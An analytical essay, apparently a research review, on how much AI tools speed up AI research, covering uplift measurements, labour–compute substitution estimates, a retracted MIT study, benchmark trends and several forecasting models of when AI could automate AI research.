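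The bigger limitation for a forecast is that nobody directed the agents during the experiment. A researcher who checked in after five hours could have told the first agent to test its other two methods, and might then have had hundreds of useful experiments for a few hours of her time. Kirgis and colleagues' results are evidence that the automated fraction is low for whole projects of this kind, but researcher uplift on the same projects could still be large.

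### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested whether Claude could give that kind of direction. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, all from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the proposal better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

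Anthropic chose these moments because the human decision had turned out badly, so the 64% does not measure how AI judgement compares with human judgement in general. Another researcher might also have beaten the original decision most of the time, but Anthropic reports no test of this. Anthropic also compared the models' proposals with the researcher's choice at 127 moments where that choice had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

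The reweighting method can combine the two results. If a share $h$ of all decisions are strong, and the rest resemble the detours, the model's proposal is better in

$$0.64\,(1-h) + 0.20\,h$$

of cases. This is above a half only if fewer than 32% of the researchers' decisions are strong. If 80% are strong, the model's proposal is better in 29% of cases. Real sessions also contain many decisions between the two extremes, and Claude models may share opinions about what a good next step looks like, which would make one a lenient judge of another.

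Proposals could still be valuable at 29%. A researcher who can recognise the better ones avoids some detours and loses only the time it takes to read the rest, but one who can't would do worse work by following the model's advice. We can't tell from the test which is more likely, because the researchers never saw the proposals. The figure of 64% is up from 51% for a model released about five months earlier. These results are better evidence that AI judgement is improving than that it has overtaken people's.

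### The missing trial, and a paper that MIT disowned

A randomised trial among machine-learning researchers could settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one. In its NanoGPT study, METR says that an experiment comparing work with and without AI assistance would be very informative but difficult to organise.

For about six months, economists thought they had similar evidence from another science. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT economics doctoral student, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output while the weakest third gained little, apparently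 because the best were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to pursue.

Newspapers covered the paper, and Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists at MIT, praised it. Then a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked them how the tool worked and how the company had used it. They could not answer his questions and took their concerns to MIT. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that its author was no longer at the university. MIT did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy.

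Nobody else had seen the data, and the paper did not name the company. It spread anyway because no other study had reported a large gain, from apparently random variation, among working scientists at a real company. It also described how AI changed the division of work between having ideas and judging them. That combination should have prompted more checking. Forecasters who used the 44% figure should remove it entirely rather than give it less weight. They should also drop the finding that AI helps the scientists with the best judgement most, because it rests on the same data. Even a genuine result would have needed to carry over from materials science, with a specialised design tool, to AI research with coding agents.

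### Whether engineering or judgement is the scarce part

The evidence fits two views of AI research. On one view, most progress comes from engineering, which AI has already made much faster. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, as Anthropic suggests, people could do that part and leave the rest to AI. Each person would then direct much more research than before, even if AI never learned to choose good questions.

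On the other view, the value of that engineering depends on judgement. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of competent experiments and learned little from them. The NanoGPT contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but could usually implement a good one quickly. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Cunningham and colleagues warn that if agents lack research taste, human labour could hold back algorithmic progress, and running more agents would become less valuable. AI might also become very good at certain kinds of optimisation but still be unable to make some of the improvements that progress requires.

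A small share of working time is compatible with both views, because the time a task takes does not measure its importance. NanoGPT also fits poorly with the claim that incremental work is easy to automate, since nearly all its recent progress came from small improvements, yet agents working alone added very little. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, as a difficulty for their own side, that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. This unknown is $q_k$ in the reweighting formula.

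Researchers disagree about how much choosing better experiments would help. Forethought interviewed five in 2024. One said that many people already choose experiments very well and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing more of those would help a great deal.

The two views differ mainly over what happens when testing an idea takes little of a researcher's time. Suppose one idea in ten works. For each idea, a researcher spends one day choosing it and interpreting the result, and four days building and testing it, so each success takes her 50 days on average. If AI cuts the building and testing to half a day of her time, a success takes 15 days, an uplift of 3.3×.

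She might then think less about each idea, since a failure now takes so little of her time. If she spends a quarter of a day per idea on choosing and interpreting, and one idea in fifteen works, each success takes 11.25 days and her uplift rises to 4.4×. If only one in forty works, each success takes 30 days and the uplift falls to 1.7×. Engineering is the scarce part if the success rate falls slowly as people think less about each idea, but if it falls quickly, the scarce part is judgement. A laboratory could estimate how quickly it falls from its records of past experiments, but none has published an estimate. Testing forty ideas instead of ten also means running four times as many experiments, which need computing power even if they take little of her time.

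## How much faster researchers speed up AI progress

If AI doubles what researchers can do, AI progress speeds up by less than a factor of two. Faster researchers soon want to run more experiments than their laboratory has chips for. AI agents also help partly as extra colleagues would, and ten people usually achieve less in a month than one person working ten times as fast. Some progress comes from training larger models, which takes more chips rather than more research.

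### Serial and parallel uplift

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguishes two meanings of uplift. Serial uplift is the factor by which everyone at a laboratory would have to speed up all their work, including meetings, to achieve as much without AI as they do with it. Parallel uplift is the factor by which the laboratory would instead have to increase its number of staff, assuming the new people were equally skilled.

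Parallel uplift is worth less because research is hard to divide. One person has to wait for another's result before designing the next experiment, two people pursue the same idea, and everyone spends time keeping the others informed. Modellers usually convert one into the other with a power:

$$\text{serial uplift} = (\text{parallel uplift})^{\lambda}.$$

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, takes the square root, so $\lambda = 0.5$. Kwa's forecasting model uses a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* compares imaginary laboratories with different amounts of staff, time and compute. It uses 0.4 as about the harshest known penalty and loosely attributes that figure to studies of software engineering.

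| Exponent $\lambda$ | Serial uplift from doubling the staff | Growth in staff that equals 2× serial uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 4× |
| 0.4 | 1.32× | 5.7× |
| 0.3 | 1.23× | 10× |
| 0.1 | 1.07× | 1,024× |

Nobody appears to have measured this exponent for AI research, and AI agents may coordinate better or worse than people do. Forecasters still have to choose a value, because some published figures are for serial uplift and others are for parallel uplift. Kwa's estimate of 2.5× for Anthropic is serial. The 1.67× implied by OpenAI's question about trading headcount for coding agents is parallel, which is equivalent to a serial uplift of 1.29× under the square-root rule.

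The share of labour that AI replaces also depends on whether a laboratory cuts hours or staff. With a serial uplift of 2, the same staff could do their old research in half the hours, so AI would replace 50% of the hours. If the laboratory kept full hours and cut staff instead, the square-root rule implies that it would need only a quarter of them, because a smaller team loses less to coordination. AI would then replace 75% of the jobs.

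### Greenblatt's rule

To get from serial uplift to the speed of research, Greenblatt uses

$$\text{research speed} = (\text{serial uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{experimental compute})^{0.45},$$

with each quantity measured as a multiple of its level without AI assistance. The exponents add up to 1 because a laboratory whose staff and experiments all ran three times as fast would do research three times as fast. The rule describes the pace at a given moment and ignores the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

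With compute fixed, the 2.83× uplift that Kwa derived from Anthropic's code output speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5×.

These figures cover only research on better algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which researchers' uplift doesn't speed up. An uplift of 2.83× makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast, so the overall progress multiplier is 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or 1.51×. Doubling the overall rate of progress would require algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 5.3×. Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8× for the same doubling.

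The exponents are Greenblatt's own judgement, and he considers labour exponents as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. That uncertainty matters more than whether the uplift is taken to be 2.5× or 2.83×.

| Labour exponent | Research speed at 2.83× uplift | Progress multiplier at 2.83× uplift | Uplift that doubles research speed | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
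| 0.3 | 1.37× | 1.24× | 10× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.77× | 1.51× | 3.5× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.07× | 1.71× | 2.7× | 3.7× |

Spending offers an indirect check. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company minimises its costs, the effect of 1% more of an input is proportional to that input's share of spending. Otherwise the company could get more research for the same money by shifting spending from one input to another. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a compute exponent of about two-thirds, which leaves about a third for labour. With a labour exponent of one-third, an uplift of 2.83× would speed up research by only 1.41×.

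Salaries buy more researchers, not faster ones, so the share of spending that goes to salaries is evidence about the value of parallel labour. Suppose laboratories spend half as much on researchers as on experiments, and doubling the staff has the same effect as making the existing staff 1.41× as fast ($\lambda = 0.5$). The exponent for serial uplift is then 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.4$ it is 0.56, almost exactly Greenblatt's figure. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although it assumes that laboratories know what each input is worth to them.

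Anthropic seems to expect labour to have a much smaller effect. When its staff reported a 4× productivity gain, the company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40×. If Anthropic meant serial uplift, and if larger training runs account for a third of progress, this implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt is very sceptical that a 40× serial uplift would only double progress, and suggests that Anthropic publish its model or have outsiders review it. The 4× may not correspond to serial uplift, in which case the two estimates don't conflict.

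After Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April, Greenblatt guessed that the company's serial uplift was about 1.55×. By his rule, that speeds up overall progress by 1.18×. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate, in which a 1.6× speedup in engineering speeds up overall progress by 1.15× to 1.2×. Greenblatt and Kwa therefore disagree about the size of the uplift, but Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents to convert it into overall progress.

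### How easily labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's rule assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experimental compute. If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up progress without more compute. Researchers can think longer about each experiment and test more ideas at small scale, but eventually they need a large run to find out whether an idea works.

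The constant-elasticity formula shows when this matters. The following table keeps compute fixed and gives labour a weight of 0.55.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed at 2.83× uplift | Research speed at 30× uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.55× | 2.1× |
| 0.7 | 1.67× | 3.6× |
| 1 (Greenblatt's rule) | 1.77× | 6.5× |
| 2.58 | 1.92× | 13× |

The elasticity makes little difference at today's uplift unless it is close to zero, but it becomes decisive as AI takes over most research labour. Forethought's interviews can't narrow it down. Under the square-root rule, thirty copies of each employee working at thirty times the speed amount to a serial uplift of about 164×. Research would then be 4.8 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.7 and 16.5 times as fast with an elasticity of 1, and both figures fall within the interviewees' guesses of 2 to 20 times.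 Greenblatt also trusts his rule only for increases below about 30×.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the case for a bottleneck draws on estimates from other industries, such as an elasticity of about 0.7 for American manufacturing. Applying such a figure to AI over a wide range of inputs gives odd results. With an elasticity of 0.7 and the weights above, unlimited compute could speed up research by at most 4×. The same formula, fitted to a laboratory with today's staff and an abacus, would have predicted that modern chips could make its research at most four times as fast. The elasticity may therefore be higher than 0.7, or it may change as the inputs grow, so an estimate from one period may not hold for the next.

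### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' own choices. They reasoned that when researchers become expensive relative to chips, a company that can replace labour with compute will do so. If $K$ is research compute, $H$ the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs satisfies

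$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}.$$

The slope is the elasticity, $\sigma$. If wages double relative to the price of compute and $\sigma$ is 2.58, the company will use six times as much compute per employee. If $\sigma$ is zero, compute per employee will stay the same.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, eleven of them from DeepMind. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wage data for DeepMind and some for OpenAI came from financial statements, and the rest came from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

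The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. An elasticity this high would make the two good substitutes, so extra labour could keep speeding up research even without extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models. As models grow, each such experiment takes more compute, so a laboratory with ten times the chips may be able to run no more of them than before. In this version they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for:

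$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln K_{\text{train}} + \text{constant},$$

where $K_{\text{train}}$ is the compute used to train models. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Companies shifted their spending from labour towards compute as a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, which is what we would expect if compute could replace labour. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages over the same period, so the shift is also what we would expect if researchers couldn't do without them.

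Both results survived most of Whitfill and Wu's checks.

| Version of the analysis | Elasticity, all research compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

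Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which would make labour and compute weak complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards also has a standard error of 0.67, which is too large to tell whether they are substitutes or complements.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report, which put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments implies a ratio 27 times as high. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor throughout, the error changes only the constant in the equation and not the elasticity, but a true ratio that changed over time would affect the elasticity.

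This problem affects the second version most, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so this version's close fit is less impressive than it looks.

The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer. Four companies is also a very small sample, and their demand for chips and researchers may have affected the prices they paid. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, still called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model published the following month, leaves experimental compute for future research.

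### Experiments that could settle it

A laboratory could measure how much faster researchers speed up AI progress by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising compute budgets, as well as testing how improvements found at small scale carry over to larger models and how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data.

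Cunningham and colleagues warn that randomly reassigning staff and chips is expensive. They suggest that a laboratory instead vary the amount of AI labour by changing each team's allowance for running agents. The result would be more relevant to automation, but it might not apply to human researchers.

The easiest proposed test is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Greenblatt's rule and the square-root penalty together predict answers of 1.21×, 1.37× and 1.65×. If labour and compute were needed in fixed proportions, the first two answers would be 1×. But an elasticity of 0.5 predicts 1.19×, 1.29× and 1.63×, and managers can't guess accurately enough to distinguish these from the first set. The survey could rule out an extreme bottleneck, but it would need questions about much larger changes to distinguish between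 the less extreme possibilities.

### Whether progress has sped up

If AI has already made researchers much more productive, models should be improving faster. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. In its *System Card* for Mythos Preview (April 2026), the company judged that it was well short of this. It had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they had made those advances without significant help from AI.

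The company added that earlier models, not Mythos Preview, would have caused any speed-up visible by then. Greenblatt thinks this reasoning is backward, because a stronger model should speed up research more than the weaker ones did.

The threshold excludes acceleration from buying more chips. Kwa gives an example in which a laboratory's compute grows eightfold over two years while its researchers' uplift reaches 3.5×. Research input would then be 5.1 times its former level, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of two.

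Outsiders can track AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. That change came ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so coding agents can't explain it. The rate has barely changed since then. Epoch AI put it at 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. It was about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

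This is weaker evidence against a large uplift than it appears. If code output at every leading laboratory grew as fast as at Anthropic, and Greenblatt's rule is right, AI would have made research run 1.29 times as fast in the last quarter of 2025, 1.62 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.77 times in the second. Algorithms would normally contribute about 10 of the 15 points a year, so the extra research would be worth about four points by the end of June. If new research takes six months to reach a released model, only about two of those points would have appeared by September. That is less than two months of ordinary progress, and a single strong or weak release could hide it.

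In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam interpreted the steady trend as evidence against a runaway process. He argued that progress showed no sign of accelerating, that AI could automate only short stretches of research, and that returns to research diminish. He estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

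The measured trend could stay steady even if AI is speeding up research, and the delay between research and release is only one possible reason. Problems may also be getting harder, so that extra effort is needed just to maintain the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, which implies that laboratories have needed ever more effort to keep the same pace. A 1.77× increase in effort equals only about six months of that growth. Slower growth in training compute could also offset faster research, while faster growth could be mistaken for an effect of AI. An acceleration might also not show up in the index if its benchmarks don't measure what has improved.

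In May, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic was releasing stronger models quickly, but concluded that it was too early to tell whether this was an acceleration. Evidence from inside the company has since made an acceleration there more likely. According to Woodhouse in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic had acknowledged by early November 2026 that its pace could be twice what it was in 2024–2025. This supersedes its earlier statements that it was well short of a doubling, but "could be" allows for a smaller change, and the threshold also requires AI to be the cause.

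METR used unpublished data from Anthropic, including the company's internal version of the capabilities index, to examine what caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes these findings.

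If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the progress multiplier is 1.8×. By Greenblatt's rule, that requires a serial uplift of about 4.2×, well above Kwa's 2.5× for the second quarter. The uplift may have grown since then, or labour may matter more than an exponent of 0.55 implies. But both inputs are uncertain. METR's 80% is a guess, and outsiders can't check the internal index. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts that progress is accelerating but asks whether forecasters who changed their timelines after the report should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

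In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam still doubts the popular forecasts. He cites OpenAI's internal records, in which the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. He used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. His figures are compatible with METR's finding, because AI could greatly speed up a laboratory by completing more short tasks while people still manage the long ones.

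## How forecasting models use the measured effects

To predict when AI could take over AI research, forecasters need to know how much AI helps researchers now and how quickly that help is growing. They lack good measurements from frontier laboratories, so they choose values for both after looking at trials, staff surveys and each other's estimates. Their forecasts usually depend more on the growth rate than on today's level, and the growth rate is harder to measure.

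### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built an influential early model in 2023. His *Takeoff speeds report* is about the share of all cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" perform, meaning that an organisation could profitably use AI for them within a year if it made this a priority. He weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020.

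Davidson breaks work into the smallest possible subtasks to avoid tasks that AI can only partly do. If a coding assistant writes a function and the programmer checks it, AI has done the writing but not the checking. A forecaster could use this idea to convert the result of an early trial into the fraction of work automated. The developers in Peng and colleagues' exercise finished in 55.8% less time with Copilot, which would mean that AI did 55.8% of the work. If a researcher spends half her week on similar coding, AI would do 28% of her work. Davidson was much more cautious about AI in general, and thought the systems of the time were not close to performing 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy.

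Converting time saved into an automated fraction fails when people work more slowly with AI. METR's early-2025 trial would give an automated fraction of minus 19%, although its models were better than the early Copilot and certainly completed some subtasks. Time saved is a net figure, so we can't infer from it how many subtasks the AI performed.

In Davidson's model, people move to the remaining tasks as AI takes over others, and research speeds up. He also assumes that investors put much more money into AI once it can automate about 6% of cognitive work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his best guess is that going from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating 100% requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that this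 takes about three years in the model, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later.

A productivity figure can show how far along this path AI already is. If AI reaches 20% a year earlier than expected and the rest of the path takes as long as before, it also reaches 100% a year earlier. But the length of the path depends on the 10,000×, which no study of coding assistants measured. In a talk, Davidson also asked laboratories to measure their employees' productivity gains with surveys and randomised trials, as an early warning that AI was accelerating its own development.

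### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. In the original version, the predicted date depended on METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. The modellers had to guess what horizon an automated coder would have and whether the trend would steepen. According to Thomas Kwa's METR note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter for the steepening could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

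Present-day uplift had a smaller role, setting how much AI was already speeding up progress. The model's website gave a median of 1.6× for the start of 2026, but one of the modellers said in the comments on *A simpler AI timelines model* that this was out of date and should have been 1.8×. The 1.8× figure is a parallel uplift, equivalent to a serial uplift of 1.34× under the model's square-root rule.

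In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a version that relies mainly on uplift, and explained it with a simpler model that has three parameters. With no help from AI, uplift is 1×, so the modellers extrapolate the gain, uplift minus one. If today's coding uplift is $U_0$ and the gain doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months the uplift is

$$U(t) = 1 + (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d},$$

and it reaches the level of an automated coder, $U_{\text{AC}}$, after

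$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, uses medians of 2× for today's uplift, five months for the doubling time and 20× for an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one value at a time and counts from mid-August 2026.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Automated coder arrives |
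|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04× | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.5× | October 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4× | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 8 months | June 2029 |
| An automated coder has an uplift of 32× | September 2028 |
| An automated coder has an uplift of 100× | May 2029 |

Halving today's gain delays the forecast date by exactly one doubling time. Someone who thinks uplift is 1.5× rather than 2× has halved the gain, from 100% to 50%, so their forecast is only five months later than Kokotajlo's. A change in the doubling time, by contrast, alters the length of every remaining doubling.

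Kokotajlo treats 1.04×, from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound for present uplift. He also considers the 4× from Anthropic's staff poll and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7× for all AI research labour. For an automated coder, the full model gives 32×, but he lowers this to 20× because AI may do coding tasks less efficiently than humans, which the model does not account for.

The evidence is weakest for the doubling time. An Anthropic survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 found a median uplift of 1.25×. Seven months later, the median was 4× for Mythos Preview. The gain had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which would mean a doubling about every two months. However, Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term capability trend, so the modellers treated it as if it had come out later, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose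 five months, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and to Eli Lifland, another forecaster.

If staff always reported twice their true gain, the doubling time would still be right. But the two surveys differed in their respondents and summary statistics as well as the model. The 1.25× is a median for people chosen because they used Claude Code heavily, and the 4× is a geometric mean for research teams. If the true uplift with Mythos Preview was 2× and the earlier figure was accurate, the adjusted doubling time would be 6.3 months, which would move the simple forecast to November 2028.

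The project's own estimates suggest a similar rate. If the 2× for August is a serial uplift, as the word "speedup" implies, the gain rose from 0.34 to 1 in about seven and a half months, doubling every 4.8 months. This is weak support, since both numbers are guesses from the same group. The group has also since lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025.

The full model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. The modellers need today's uplift, the shape of the curve, and the capability at which AI alone could do the full range of coding tasks. In the new version, they enter the present doubling time and the model calculates that capability. Uplift then grows faster than exponentially as AI approaches the automated coder level, and AI speeds up its own development along the way. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update quoted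 the resulting dates from the website for Kokotajlo's settings as a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

The August update also corrected an error in how the model used uplift. The modellers had treated the current rate of AI progress as the rate people would have achieved without AI's help. Measured trends already include AI's growing contribution, so a model that adds it again predicts too early a date for an automated coder.

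Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the three forecasts share the rest of the model, and the same people chose the inputs, so they are not fully independent. The AI Futures Project says its members tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. It also says Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his parameters.

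The forecasters also adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead's settings produced a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for unknown flaws in the model, which helped when he did it with the previous model. For all the dates, the forecasters assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down.

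Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and a body of evidence, but evidently still interpret the uplift data quite differently. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader observed that their predictions of when AI would match top experts had not moved closer together, although Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Lifland called this somewhat concerning.

### Kwa's simpler model

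Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand, and cut the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. He assumes that AI either automates a research task completely or doesn't help with it, that people spend all their time on the tasks that remain, and that research needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI automates a fraction $f$ of the work, human labour becomes $1/(1-f)$ times as effective. The model is

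$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad \ln\frac{f}{1-f} = v\,\ln\frac{CS}{E_{50}}.$$

$S$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $L$ is human labour and $C$ is compute. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much labour and compute contribute, and $\beta$ sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. In the second equation, $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the work, and $v$ sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

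Kwa put $f$ between 0.25 and 0.5 for January 2026, which corresponds to a parallel uplift of 1.33× to 2×. This conversion treats the labour replaced and the automated fraction as the same number, although the two can differ widely.

The median forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032. To show how much today's uplift matters, the table gives the number of years from January 2026 to 99% automation. It assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, the product of Kwa's starting rates of 5× for algorithms and 2.6× for compute. The last three columns cover Kwa's range for $1/v$, from fast automation to slow.

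| Uplift in January 2026 | Automated fraction | $1/v$ = 1.5 | $1/v$ = 2.85 | $1/v$ = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33× | 25% | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 1.6× | 37.5% | 3.0 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2× | 50% | 2.7 years | 5.1 years | 7.5 years |

In the middle column, varying present uplift across its whole range changes the result by a little over a year, while varying $1/v$ across its range changes it by about five years. In Kwa's full simulations, where AI speeds up work on algorithms and compute grows more slowly after 2029, $1/v$ and $\beta$ also matter most, and the other parameters have modest effects.

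Under the same equation, going from 20% to 99% automation takes about 8,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range, and about 25 million times as much in the middle. Davidson's figure of 10,000 times is therefore close to Kwa's fastest case, although Davidson's percentages refer to all cognitive work and Kwa's only to AI research.

Kwa suggested estimating $v$ from the change in uplift over time. If AI had automated 37.5% of the work at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier, then $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$ rose by at least 0.88 in a year. At that rate, automation would reach 99% in a little under six years, near the end of 2031. But the result is very sensitive to the 2025 value. If 10% was automated at the start of 2025 (an uplift of 1.11×) instead of 20% (1.25×), reaching 99% would take only three years. METR's trial in early 2025 found a slowdown, for which the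 equation has no valid value of $f$, and its confidence interval was too wide to distinguish between those two uplifts. Using the AI Futures Project's corrected uplift of 1.8× for 2026, with 20% automated a year earlier, gives about four years.

In the same discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project said the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and doubted that uplift data could narrow forecasts much when there was so little evidence about the level or trend of uplift. Kwa agreed that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's results. A reader commenting on *A simpler AI timelines model* warned that precise models tend to make people overconfident, and that dropping an uncertain parameter doesn't remove the uncertainty behind it.

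Another commenter changed the model so that a shortage of compute could hold back research. To his surprise, this delayed the result by perhaps two years. When he then turned off algorithmic progress completely, growing compute and the assumed curve were still enough for the model to reach 99% automation by 2045. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the second equation. Kwa chose it because it is the simplest S-shaped curve and because it seemed intuitive that each advance would automate a constant share of the remaining labour. Kwa agreed that the curve's shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

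### Whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues don't forecast a date. They ask whether AI would keep accelerating its own progress if laboratories stopped adding people and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

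$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon \times k > 1.$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, and their ratio is the return to research. $\varepsilon$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. $k$ is the number of index points AI gains when $\ln A$ rises by 1, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency.

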